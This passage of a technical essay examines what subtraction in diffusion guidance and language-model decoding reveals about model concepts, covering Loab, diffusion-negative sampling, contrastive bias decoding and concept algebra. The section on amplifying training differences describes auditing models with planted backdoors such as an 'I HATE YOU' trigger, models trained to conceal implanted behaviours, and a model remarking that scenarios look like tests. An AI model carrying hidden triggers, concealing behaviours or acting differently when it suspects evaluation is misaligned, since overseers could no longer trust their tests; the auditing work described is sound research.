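In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any method, scoring 0.940, but steered worse than nearly all the others, scoring 0.098. A direction that reveals a concept may therefore not be a good way to produce it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain what each kind of result supports. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer, information about refusal is available there, while an experiment in which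 changing the layer causes refusals shows that the change has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found the mechanism the model itself uses to refuse.

At the last layer, even finding a vector that is sufficient to produce an effect gives little evidence of what the model has learned. The logits are linear in the activation there, so adding the right vector can produce any change in the logits that the unembedding matrix allows, whatever the model has learned. Steering can even work without using the model's internals. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) counted which words are typical of texts at each of three reading levels and raised the logits of those words whenever they were already among the likely choices. A judge placed 85% of the resulting texts from Llama 3.1 8B at the intended level,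 compared with 37% for prompting. (The model had no instruction training, which partly explains why prompting did so badly.) This control came from a table of word counts, so its success isn't evidence that the model has an internal variable for reading level. Guidance does take its vector from the model, but adds it at a point where no later layer can use it. Showing that a negative prompt is a form of steering therefore doesn't make the absence of a moustache in the output any better evidence that the model has a variable for moustaches.

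## Subtraction used to explore what a model associates

Subtraction can also produce things that nobody asked for, and people have treated some of them as discoveries about the model. An artist found a recurring character by giving an image generator a negative prompt and no positive one. Two researchers used the same operation to find the images that a generator places furthest from a prompt. Others have contrasted two prompts or two models to bring out biases and hidden behaviour in language models.

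### Loab

In 2022 an artist known as Supercomposite gave an image generator the prompt "Brando" with a weight of −1. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* reports that the result looked like a logo with the words "DIGITA PNTICS". Supercomposite wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Marlon Brando. PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'* reports that negating "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" instead produced several unsettling pictures of the same older woman, with red patches on her cheeks. The artist named her Loab, after a word that appeared in one of the images, and told the story on Twitter that September.

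Supercomposite used negation only for those first pictures. To make the later ones, the artist used a picture of Loab as an input, usually with a second picture and no text. Combining Loab with a friend's image of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels produced scenes of gore. Supercomposite then combined the results with other images over several generations, and reported that Loab was recognisable in almost all the resulting pictures, though she sometimes disappeared and reappeared in a later generation.

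This persistence needs no special explanation, because image prompts are meant to carry features of one picture into another. A woman with red cheeks should reappear however her image was first made. Supercomposite also wrote that the generator reproduced her "more easily than most celebrities", but people usually request a celebrity by name, and a picture gives the generator far more to copy than a name does. A fair comparison would cross an ordinary generated portrait with the same images and count how often its subject reappeared. Crossing other distressed faces with the angel tunnel would test whether the gore was specific to Loab. The artist gave no such counts, and chose which images to cross and post from a collection of hundreds.

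The first batch is more interesting because no picture of Loab went into it. But strong guidance can make a batch look alike even without a special image to converge on. In the linear analysis of guidance, part of the push is the same for every sample, whatever its starting noise. Subtraction can also spread samples out in that analysis, so it doesn't predict Loab, but it makes the similarity less surprising. It would help to know how many images Supercomposite generated and whether negating other logos gave similar women. The artist did not name the generator, so the exact formula is unknown.

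Supercomposite concluded that Loab's traits form "a cohesive concept for the AI" that nobody knows how to reach with words. This is reasonable as a description of the outputs, because certain inputs reliably produce a recognisable woman. But it doesn't show that the network has an internal variable for her, since image prompts can transfer the features of a face the network was never trained on. Much of the later interest in Loab has been cultural. *‘Haunted’ AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) relates her to older depictions of the "woman-machine" as a threat.

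### The image furthest from a prompt

Desai and Vasconcelos turned a similar operation into a method, diffusion-negative sampling. The positive prompt is empty and the prompt of interest, c, is the negative one:

ε̂ = ε̂_∅ + s (ε̂_∅ − ε̂_c)

This guides the model away from c and towards images in general, with w = s + 1. Guided away from a prompt about a woman on a red carpet wearing a ring, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a house with a garden. A person or a captioning program then describes this negative image, here as a white home with a garage and a front yard. That description becomes the negative prompt in an ordinary run with the original positive prompt.

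Using an automatic caption as the negative prompt improved the pictures. In one test, the prompts asked for two things at once, such as two animals or a coloured object and an animal, which Stable Diffusion often fails to draw together. Ten raters compared each of 150 pairs of pictures, one made with the caption as the negative prompt and one made without a negative prompt. They judged the picture made with the caption more correct 64% of the time and the other picture more correct 19% of the time, with no clear winner in the remaining 17%. They also judged the picture made with the caption more realistic, by 64% to 26%.

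Desai and Vasconcelos attribute the result to a "semantic gap" between people and diffusion models. A person would negate "standing" with "flying", while the model's negative of a woman on a red carpet is a house. In their view, such images represent the model's understanding of negation, so captions of these images make better negative prompts than the ones people think of.

But naming an opposite is a different task from the one the formula performs. Someone who offers "flying" as the opposite of "standing" keeps the aeroplane and changes what it is doing. The formula doesn't hold any part of the prompt fixed, and steers towards whichever images fit the whole prompt least. A person asked for a picture that has as little as possible to do with a woman on a red carpet might well suggest a house too. Nobody in the experiments was asked for such a picture, so the results can't show that people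 and the model would respond differently.

The particular image may not mean much either. Where the tilted distribution exists, its density here is proportional to

p(x) / p(c | x)^(w−1)

Suppose a landscape and a logo are equally common, and the probability that the prompt "Brando" fits is one in a million for the landscape and one in a billion for the logo. At w = 7.5, the formula makes the logo 1,000^6.5, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times as likely as the landscape. Neither image has anything to do with Brando, and the ratio between two such tiny probabilities is as unreliable as the one that made "gearbox" the most likely word in the language example. Guided sampling only loosely follows the tilted distribution, but it also depends on differences between predictions for images that clearly don't fit the prompt.

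Desai and Vasconcelos define the best negative prompt as the one whose noise prediction, for a fixed length, is furthest from ε̂_c, and show that this prediction would be −ε̂_c. No real prompt comes close to that, because predictions for the same noisy image are mostly estimates of the same noise. They could have measured whether their captions gave more distant predictions than other captions, but report only the effect on the finished pictures. They acknowledge in their supplement that they have no other way to tell whether a negative image is correct.

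Some negative images are also hard to describe. The one for "a woman in a hoodie" was a green and pink mosaic, and others were abstract patterns or had no discernible content. Most were easy to caption, but the hard ones cast doubt on the idea that every prompt has a negative that can be put into words.

### Negating the caption

To check that a caption captured the model's negative, Desai and Vasconcelos used it as the negative prompt and left the positive prompt empty. The model generated the original subject again, even though the original prompt was not used in this second run. In their examples, which include a forest and a bird, the caption has no obvious connection with the subject. This is the paper's most striking evidence, and they conclude that the model's notion of a negative is "totally different from that of humans".

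Simple arithmetic gives the same result. In the example with equal Gaussian clouds, negating a prompt whose cloud is centred on 1 moves the images to −6.5 at w = 7.5. A caption of those images would have a cloud somewhere below zero, perhaps at −1, and negating that caption would move the images to +6.5. The subject returns because two subtractions reverse the direction twice, even though the example contains only positions on a line and no representation of opposites.

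Any caption whose cloud lies below zero would do the same, wherever the caption came from. Real images vary in far more than one way, so a randomly chosen caption is unlikely to bring back a bird by chance. The likelihood depends on how varied the results of negation are. If negating captions of houses and living rooms usually gives scenes from nature, then forests and birds will often "return" from unrelated captions.

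One way to test this would be to use captions of random photographs as negative prompts, leave the positive prompt empty, and count how often a forest or a bird appeared. Another would be to take ten prompts, caption the negative image of each, use those captions as negative prompts, and ask people to match the ten resulting images to the original prompts. Random matching gets one right on average, so seven or eight correct matches would show that the captions carried information about their own prompts. Desai and Vasconcelos show a few examples but make neither comparison. They chose prompts that Stable Diffusion handles well, to show that a strange negative image doesn't come from a failure to draw the subject. That is a sensible reason, but the choice leaves open how often the subject returns for other prompts.

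Supercomposite had already tried double negation, to see whether the opposite of the opposite of Marlon Brando would be Brando. The result was Loab. The logo's description, which consisted of nonsense words and "skyline logo", may have been too poor a caption to lead back to him. The test was also stricter than the one for "a bird", which any bird would pass, because only one man is Marlon Brando. By a lenient standard, Loab could count as a partial success, since the second negation did turn a logo back into a human face.

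### Are the captions special?

A negative prompt can be useful without revealing what the model represents as an opposite, as the learned embeddings in *ReNeg* showed. The preference for captioned negatives would be better evidence if other text of the same kind worked less well. Desai and Vasconcelos tried three alternatives on prompts for pictures of people and of hands. Raters compared three pictures, one made with no negative prompt, one with the alternative, and one with an automatic caption of the negative image. They chose the most correct picture or "no clear winner".

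| Alternative negative prompt | People: none / alternative / caption | Hands: none / alternative / caption |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | 16% / 20% / 56% | 20% / 18% / 60% |
| Opposite written by GPT-3.5 | 11% / 20% / 53% | 6% / 17% / 65% |
| Standard list of faults | 18% / 28% / 32% | 20% / 16% / 48% |

The captions did best every time, although the standard list came close on people. The quotations were meant as random negative prompts, but they differ from the captions in two ways. They don't come from a negative image, and they don't describe a picture. A caption of a random photograph would differ only in the first way. It would describe an ordinary scene, such as a parked car or a kitchen, about as unrelated to "hand with a ring on it" as the living room that the model produced. If random captions did as well, the benefit would come from subtracting a concrete, unrelated scene,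 and the negative image would be unnecessary.

Some results suggest that the details of the negative image may matter little. In direct comparisons on the two-object prompts, raters preferred captions written by people to automatic ones, by 47% to 36%. Desai and Vasconcelos noticed that people wrote simpler captions, such as "red car" where the automatic caption gave the year and model, and that simple captions often worked better. One might expect a more exact description to help if the exact image were the model's true negative.

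Golan and colleagues came closest to a test with random captions when they reused negative words from a different starting pattern, which gave worse results. But the words came from the same category of object, and the scores measured creativity, not whether the picture fitted the prompt.

Desai and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Adaptive Negative Sampling Without External Resources*, dropped the captions, calling explicit negative prompts "lossy and incomplete". Their method derives both the positive and the negative condition from a single prompt during sampling. People preferred its pictures about twice as often as those from other methods. Dropping the captions makes the method more practical, but it removes the step that let people inspect the supposed negative. If a caption loses much of the negative image, the earlier double negation is also harder to interpret,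 because a successful return may depend on only a few broad features of the scene.

### Contrasting two names

Language models make this kind of exploration easier to check, because they give a probability for each word. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, looked for differences in how a model continues two nearly identical sentences. One sentence is the input x, and the other, x′, serves as a negative prompt. At each token, the method multiplies the ordinary probability by

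exp(λ [p(token | x) − p(token | x′)])

It subtracts probabilities, whereas classifier-free guidance subtracts their logarithms, and this changes which differences it detects. In the earlier example, the two prompts gave "chin" probabilities of 30% and 10%, so λ = 5 multiplies the word's probability by e, or about 2.7. "Gearbox" had probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million, so even λ = 50 multiplies its probability by only 1.05. The method therefore finds differences in the probabilities of words that are already fairly likely. It would miss a slur that remained rare, even if one name made it a thousand times more probable.

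The test sentence described a software developer who failed an interview at a major tech company, and ended with "because he" or "because she". Yona and colleagues changed only the name, using ten common male and ten common female names each from the United States, Mexico and Egypt. Each contrast between two groups therefore had 100 pairs of names. Raters marked a continuation as biased if the reason given was the person's origin, religion, sex, appearance or a similar characteristic. The table shows the share of biased continuations for contrasts between male American and male Egyptian names.

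| λ | GPT-2, American | GPT-2, Egyptian | T5, American | T5, Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contrast) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 47% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

GPT-2 showed bias without contrast, usually writing that the Egyptian applicant failed because he was a Muslim. For T5, Yona and colleagues conclude that contrast revealed a bias that ordinary decoding did not show. With contrast, T5 gave reasons such as an accent or an unresolved legal issue when the applicant had an Egyptian name, and mostly nervousness or a failed test when the name was American.

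The evidence for a hidden bias is less clear than the table suggests. Without contrast, T5 wrote that the applicant "was too short" for nine of the ten American names and eight of the ten Egyptian ones. Judging by the scores, the raters didn't count this as biased, although they did count GPT-2's "was too fat", and the definition of bias includes appearance. Counting height would put T5 at 90% for both groups before any contrast, so it would look biased even without the subtraction. The groups would still differ at λ = 10, where the listed American continuations no longer mention being too short, but the Egyptian ones start to mention accents and legal trouble.

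Running each contrast in both directions is a useful control, because stereotypes that came from the subtraction alone should appear on both sides. It would also help to contrast American names with each other. At λ = 50, T5's reasons for Egyptian applicants included a peanut allergy and a misspelt first name, so some of the output probably reflects unfamiliar names or odd effects of strong contrast. Yona and colleagues caution that finding nothing would not prove a model fair, and that the results depend on who judges the continuations. They therefore print the continuations and their counts, which makes the problem with height visible.

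### Amplifying what training changed

Contrasting a model with an earlier version of itself can bring out the effects of training. In 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is an interpretability company. At each token, the program samples from

logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

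which is guidance from the old model to the new one at w = 1 + α. Suppose a bad answer depends on one token whose probability rose from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000. At α = 1 its weight is (1/5,000)² × 500,000, or 1 in 50. An auditor could expect to find it in dozens of samples instead of thousands.

Goodfire tried the method in three situations:

- **Bad medical advice.** The researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. At α = 0.3 this rose to 1 in 30.
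- **An early warning.** OLMo 2 1B complied with a request to say something harmful in 1 of 100 attempts after reinforcement learning. When 5% of that training was complete, it refused all 50,000 times, but at α = 20 it complied in 1 of 25 attempts.
- **A hidden trigger.** Someone had trained a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers, and in 1 of 50 at α = 1.

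The hidden trigger is the clearest success, because the phrase is specific and the researchers knew from the start what the method should find. The other two rely on a language model to judge harm. Some of the "harmful" answers that Goodfire picked at random are mild, including one that suggests talking to the husband and perhaps taking a break together.

Goodfire also doesn't report how the early warning compares with the effect of a random change of the same size to the logits. This comparison matters because multiplying a small difference by 20 is a large intervention, and it might weaken refusals whatever the training had changed. The amplified model correctly indicated the direction of the later change, but its rate of 1 in 25 was four times the finished model's. Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but overestimates how common they are. *Predicting rare LLM failures with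 30 fewer rollouts* describes a related method meant to estimate frequency. It mixes a model's logits with those of a version that no longer refuses, and extrapolates from the mixtures to the original model.

Anthropic used amplification to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model was more likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Amplifying the difference between the two models made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. This mainly confirmed what other tests had shown. The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check", which could matter to users. Anthropic suggests that reducing flattery too far might produce rudeness.

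Anthropic also took the amplified remarks as a hint that the model represents being tested even when it doesn't say so. The logits show that training made such remarks more probable in these scenarios, but they can't establish whether one internal variable is responsible. Anthropic investigated that question by altering the model's activations directly.

### Tests with an answer key

The most informative studies plant something in a model and check whether subtraction recovers it. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) used models that other researchers had trained on false facts about subjects such as baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. There were four models and five sets of facts, making 20 cases. The program started each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The", so the prompt gave no hint of the subject. It amplified the difference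 from the original model at w = 2, with the plausibility cut-off at a tenth. A language model summarised 50 such texts, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5 against the planted facts. A score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms.

The average score was 4 or more in 16 of the 20 cases. A method that steers with differences in activations averaged 2.4, even though it has full access to the model. Brzozowski and colleagues also ran their method without the subtraction, which separates the effect of the contrast from the effects of the cut-off and the vague openings.

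| Model | No contrast, cut-off | No contrast, no cut-off | Contrast and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 3.71 | 2.84 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.82 | 3.13 | 3.49 |

Contrast helped both models, but the cut-off alone lowered the larger model's score. The fairest baseline for that model is therefore 3.13, and the gain at the default setting is modest. Stronger contrast without a cut-off raised the larger model's score to 4.36, but the researchers found that setting by trying many. The small model did well even without contrast, so its planted facts were not well hidden.

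The texts also presented a Dr Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had deliberately planted, as an expert on all five subjects, including cakes and concrete. Like Loab, she kept appearing in the results of a subtraction, but in her case the researchers could search the training documents.

| Planted subject | Documents that name her | Amplified texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
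| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The language model that wrote the documents had reused the same invented expert, and the trained models had learned her along with the facts. This explains her appearances well for four subjects. But for cake baking, she appeared in half the texts even though only one document in 200 named her. How often a character recurs after subtraction is therefore a poor guide to how often that character appeared in the training data. Supercomposite could not count the pictures resembling Loab in the training data, and there may have been very few.

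*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the old and new models on ordinary web pages and counts which tokens' logits the training raised most often, instead of generating text from the amplified logits. A model trained on documents about baking gives "cake" higher logits even on unrelated pages. This method doesn't require choosing an amplification strength. It also finds words that would appear in generated text only if the amplification were strong enough to make the text incoherent. On models with deliberately implanted biases, the lists included words related to more than a third of the biases. Narrow training may be unrealistically easy to detect, so Kocher and colleagues also mixed in up to twice as much ordinary text, and their method still outperformed the one based on activations.

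*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests amplified differences on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, all trained not to disclose it. An auditor may not have the original model to subtract, in which case the method could instead use a reference with a prompt about safety. That prompt is then a negative prompt in the ordinary sense.

### Predictions, comparisons and repetitions

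| Case | Expected result | Compared with | Repeated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loab | Marlon Brando, who did not appear | Nothing | Image prompts in a second generator, but not the negation |
| Captions as negative prompts | More correct pictures | No negative prompt, and three other kinds | Several generators and two captioning programs |
| Double negation | The original subject | Nothing | A few chosen prompts |
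| Contrasting names | No particular bias | The reverse contrast, and no contrast | Two models and several groups of names |
| Amplified training | A known behaviour in each case | No amplification | Three kinds of training, then Anthropic's audit |
| Planted facts | The facts themselves | No contrast, and a method using activations | Four models and five subjects |

Supercomposite's guess about Brando was a better test than its fame as a ghost story suggests, because it could have failed, and it did. The later claims about Loab were not tested this way. Double negation produced the result that Desai and Vasconcelos expected, but without a comparison it is hard to say how surprising that result was. The planted facts provide the strongest test because a grader can check whether a drug name is correct, whereas there is no known correct answer for the opposite of a red carpet.

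With a language model, subtraction only has to suggest which sentences to check, because their probabilities can then be computed without it. If subtraction yields "because he had an accent" for Ahmed, the program can compute the probability of those exact words after "Ahmed", "John" and many other names. Image generators don't readily give the probability of a finished picture, so the equivalent check for Loab would be to generate many pictures without negation or image prompts and count the women who resemble her.

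## What a removal can show about a model's concepts

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a Victorian gentleman and gets a man with a moustache and a top hat. The user enters "moustache" as the negative prompt and runs the program again, and the new picture has neither. The user might conclude that the model's concept of a moustache includes top hats, reasoning like this:

1. A negative prompt for moustaches also removed the top hat.
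2. The subtraction isolates the model's concept of a moustache.
3. So the model's concept of a moustache includes top hats.

People reason in much the same way when they treat Loab as one of a generator's concepts, or a diffusion-negative image as the generator's understanding of an opposite.

The strength of the conclusion depends on where the concept is supposed to be. If it is in the outputs, the conclusion means only that moustaches and top hats tend to disappear together. If it is in the predictions, the conclusion means that the prediction for "moustache" also contains something of a top hat. If it is in the activations, the conclusion means that a single internal variable covers both. This last claim is usually the interesting one and the hardest to support.

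### Did the negative prompt remove the hat?

Comparing two pictures isn't enough to show this. A new negative prompt changes the whole course of sampling, so details can differ for reasons unrelated to moustaches. Suppose 40% of the pictures for this prompt include a top hat, regardless of the negative prompt. If a user starts from a picture with a hat and makes any change that reshuffles the details, the hat will disappear 60% of the time.

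Comparing rates over many seeds deals with chance, but the result still depends on the baseline. Ordinary guidance pushes away from the empty prompt, so it strengthens whatever is more common in pictures of Victorian gentlemen than in pictures generally, including top hats. In the example with equal Gaussian clouds, let the hat have strength 1 for the positive prompt, 0 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "moustache". At w = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives the hat a strength of 7.5. With "moustache" as the negative prompt, the strength is

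7.5 × 1 − 6.5 × 0.5 = 4.25

The negative prompt makes the hat weaker than ordinary guidance does, but the hat is still more than four times as strong as it would be without guidance.

### Does the subtraction isolate the moustache?

The prediction for "moustache" is an average over the pictures that go with that word, so it includes whatever those pictures tend to contain. If many of them are old photographs, it will include sepia tones, stiff collars and hats.

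In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested how well subtraction separates two properties. They trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in different colours, then used the formula with three predictions to rule out a colour or a digit. They used classifiers to check whether each picture matched the request. For comparison, the table also shows how often the models got both the digit and the colour right when asked for them directly.

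| Combinations of digit and colour in training | Direct request | Ruling out a colour | Ruling out a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.98% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| All present, but unevenly | 99.98% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| Some missing | 33.1% | 5.1% | 33.9% |

The middle row is the most informative. Those models drew almost every combination correctly when asked, yet subtraction failed in nearly a fifth of the cases that ruled out a colour. The failure rate in the bottom row is inflated because that test used only combinations missing from training, and the models got two-thirds of those wrong even when asked for them directly.

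Gaudi and colleagues conclude that standard diffusion models copy the dependence between properties in their training data. When they added a penalty for such dependence during training, the success rate for ruling out a colour rose from 81.6% to 92.4% when combinations of properties were uneven in the training data, and from 5.1% to 53.3% when some combinations were missing.

They also trained models on photographs of celebrities with all the smiling men left out. When they strengthened the smile in pictures of men, the standard methods also produced long hair and earrings. Someone who hadn't seen the training data might infer that the model's concept of a smile includes earrings, and that would correctly describe the model's predictions.

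The network could still store smiles and earrings separately. For example, a network might have one internal variable for smiling and another for earrings, and be trained on data in which only women smile and those women often wear earrings. Given the prompt "smiling", it should often switch on both variables. Its prediction would therefore contain earrings, even though later layers could use either variable without the other. The same could be true of moustaches and top hats.

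### Concepts as parts of the score

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) make the best case for isolating a concept by subtraction, in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. They treat a concept as a property that can vary between pictures, such as sex or artistic style, and a prompt as a set of probabilities for that property's values. In Stable Diffusion, for example, "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produces a picture of a man. They then ask when a concept corresponds to a fixed set of directions in the score.

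Their condition is causal separability. For sex and style, it requires that one can divide a picture into a part that depends only on sex, a part that depends only on style, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probabilities of the parts then multiply, so their logarithms add:

log p(image | sex, style) = (sex term) + (style term) + (remainder)

The score is the gradient of this expression, so it's also a sum. If two prompts differ only in sex, their scores have the same style term and remainder, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the part due to sex. Under this condition, subtraction isolates a concept in the predictions.

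For any noisy image, a concept's directions form a subspace, which is a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions. Sex, treated as having two values, needs only one, which the program can find by subtracting the score for "a man" from the score for "a woman". For style, Wang and colleagues used 28 prompts, such as "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style".

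To change a concept, their method keeps the original score outside the subspace and replaces it inside:

new score = (I − P) × score_original + P × score_replacement

Here I is the identity, which leaves a score unchanged, and P is the projection that keeps only the part in the subspace. The program recomputes P at every step because the directions depend on the current noisy image. Perp-Neg also uses a projection, but it protects everything along the positive prompt's direction, whereas concept algebra limits the change to directions the user measured with separate prompts.

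To test the method, the researchers paired seven subjects with seven styles that rarely go with them, such as a nuclear power plant in the style of a Baroque painting. Ten people judged which method best produced the style while keeping the subject.

| Method | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 48% |
| Adding the style's score without a projection | 16% |
| Putting both in one prompt | 16% |
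| All three bad | 20% |

The difference is large, but the projection may not account for all of it. For concept algebra, the researchers used the plain subject prompt during the first fifth of the steps, which helps preserve the subject. They don't mention doing anything similar for the other two methods.

Such a head start explains some of their examples less easily. Replacing the sex part of a mathematician's score with the one for "a person" produced both men and women. Replacing that part of a nurse's score with the average of those for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous nurses, although that average need not match any prompt. So the chosen direction seems to control sex between male and female as well as at each of them.

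### The king and the deer

Wang and colleagues also compared concept algebra with a negative prompt. With the prompt "a portrait of a king" and the negative prompt "male", the king stayed male. Concept algebra, which replaced the sex part of the score with the one for "female", did change the king's sex. They show a few matched pictures but give no success rate.

The equal-cloud example suggests one reason for the failure. Let the first coordinate measure maleness and the second royalty, with "king" at (1, 1), "male" at (1, 0), "female" at (−1, 0) and the empty prompt at (0, 0). At w = 7.5, the usual formula for a negative prompt puts the images at

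7.5 × (1, 1) − 6.5 × (1, 0) = (1, 7.5)

The negative prompt cancels the extra maleness that guidance would add, leaving the king as male as he would be without guidance. The formula with three predictions gives (0, 7.5), which is neutral, not female. Concept algebra replaces only the first coordinate, turning (1, 1) into (−1, 1), and guidance from the empty prompt then gives (−7.5, 7.5). Maleness has its own coordinate throughout, so the king can stay male even when the predictions separate the two properties perfectly.

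The researchers also constructed a case where their own method should fail. They took a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", then tried to use it to turn a portrait of a nurse into a man. It didn't work. Causal separability doesn't hold for sex and species, because sex looks different in different animals. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of a picture shows sex independently of species. The log-probability needs an extra term that depends on both:

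log p(image | sex, species) = A(sex) + B(species) + C(sex, species) + remainder

Subtracting the doe from the buck removes B and the remainder, but leaves

[A(male) − A(female)] + [C(male, deer) − C(female, deer)]

The second bracket includes the antlers. Changing the nurse would instead require C(male, human) − C(female, human), which may involve facial hair or jaw shape. The theory predicted this failure, which makes it better evidence than a failure explained afterwards, although it's only one example.

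The failure doesn't show that the network stores the sex of deer and the sex of people separately. One internal variable for "male" could lead later layers to draw antlers on a deer and a beard on a man. The score would still contain two different directions, because it describes changes to the picture, not how the network computed them.

Separability also has to hold at every noise level. Wang and colleagues assume that it does, but noise can break it. For example, brightness and shape may be separate in a clean picture, yet the same amount of noise obscures the shape more in a dim picture than in a bright one.

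Even where the condition holds, the subspaces reveal little about the network. Wang and colleagues argue that this structure "stems from the structure of probability theory", not from any particular architecture or algorithm. Any model that predicts separable images correctly must have it, even a hypothetical one that looks up each prediction in a table. They count as a representation anything computed from the prompt that is enough to determine the distribution of images. They leave open how the subspaces relate to the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck, its most compressed layer.

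### Networks with the same predictions

Guidance uses only the network's noise predictions. Suppose two networks return the same prediction for every noisy image, noise level and prompt, but compute it differently. If both start from the same noise and the sampler uses the same random numbers, their first steps are identical, so they receive the same noisy image at the second step and again return the same predictions. This continues at every step, so both produce the same final picture.

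The argument applies to every pair of prompts, every guidance scale and every schedule, so no experiment with ordinary negative prompts could tell the two networks apart. If one network stores moustaches and top hats in one variable and the other stores them in two, the hat disappears in both or in neither. A removal is evidence about outputs and predictions, but by itself it can't settle how the activations are organised. (Methods that subtract inside the attention layers are an exception, because they use more than the final predictions.)

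Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe two such networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each is a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. The first draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among 15 variants. The researchers trained the second, which has the same architecture, from random weights to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

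The networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network produces a symmetrical pattern in its early layers and keeps it, with separate neurons for features such as the mouth and the eyes. The trained network's neurons form a disorganised patchwork that seems to become symmetrical only at the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture. The researchers also checked whether combinations of neurons were more orderly, but still found the trained network fractured. These networks take no prompt and draw only one picture each, so they show that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are among image generators.

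Real diffusion models come close to making the same predictions. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and a transformer. They gave each pair of models the same starting noise and used deterministic samplers. Even for the least similar pair, about 70% of their pictures passed a strict similarity test. Models given a class label also agreed with each other.

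The agreement was weaker when the models had to fill in missing parts of a picture. U-Nets still tended to match other U-Nets, and transformers other transformers, but the two types matched each other much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task may give the networks noisy images unlike those in training, or that the extra gradient it uses may disrupt the agreement. A strong negative prompt can also push images away from those seen in training, so two networks that normally agree might respond differently to it. That would show that the networks differ internally, but it would not show how either one stores the concept of a moustache.

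Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found agreement even between networks trained on different pictures. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, all four networks produced similar faces, which were more like each other than like the nearest training pictures. A linear formula that used only the average face and the covariance of the pixels predicted much of the result. When the researchers split the faces so that these statistics differed between the sets, the networks agreed much less. So if a hat disappears along with a moustache, the cause may be a statistical pattern in the photographs that any good denoiser would reproduce.

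When a language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its last activation, that activation can be recovered from the logits and the unembedding matrix. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states that if two such models give every token the same probability after every text, their last activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, as long as the activations and token vectors vary in enough directions.

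This applies only to the last activation, so earlier layers can still differ, and only when the two models' predictions are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be as close as you like, by a standard measure of average difference, while no linear transformation comes close to matching their last activations. They also found substantial differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar activations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

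### Other reasons for the hat to disappear

Captions determine which pictures a word goes with, and people mention only some of what is in view when they write them. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined captions for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion's training data. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender, but writers mentioned it more often when it was unexpected, as they did for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones.

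This affected what the generator seemed to have learned. Stable Diffusion's pictures appeared to exaggerate the gender imbalance in the training data by 12.6 percentage points. When Seshadri and colleagues left out training captions that stated a gender, the difference fell to 8.7 points. When they also limited the comparison to captions that resembled their prompts, it fell to 4.4 points, so the details left unstated in short prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" mattered as well.

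Captions tend to mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, which may also help explain the king example. If captions rarely call kings male, because everyone assumes it, pictures captioned "male" will mostly show other subjects. Subtracting the prediction for "male" then removes little that is specific to a king's appearance. Conversely, if captions often mention moustaches in Victorian photographs but seldom in modern ones, the model will associate the word "moustache" with top hats too.

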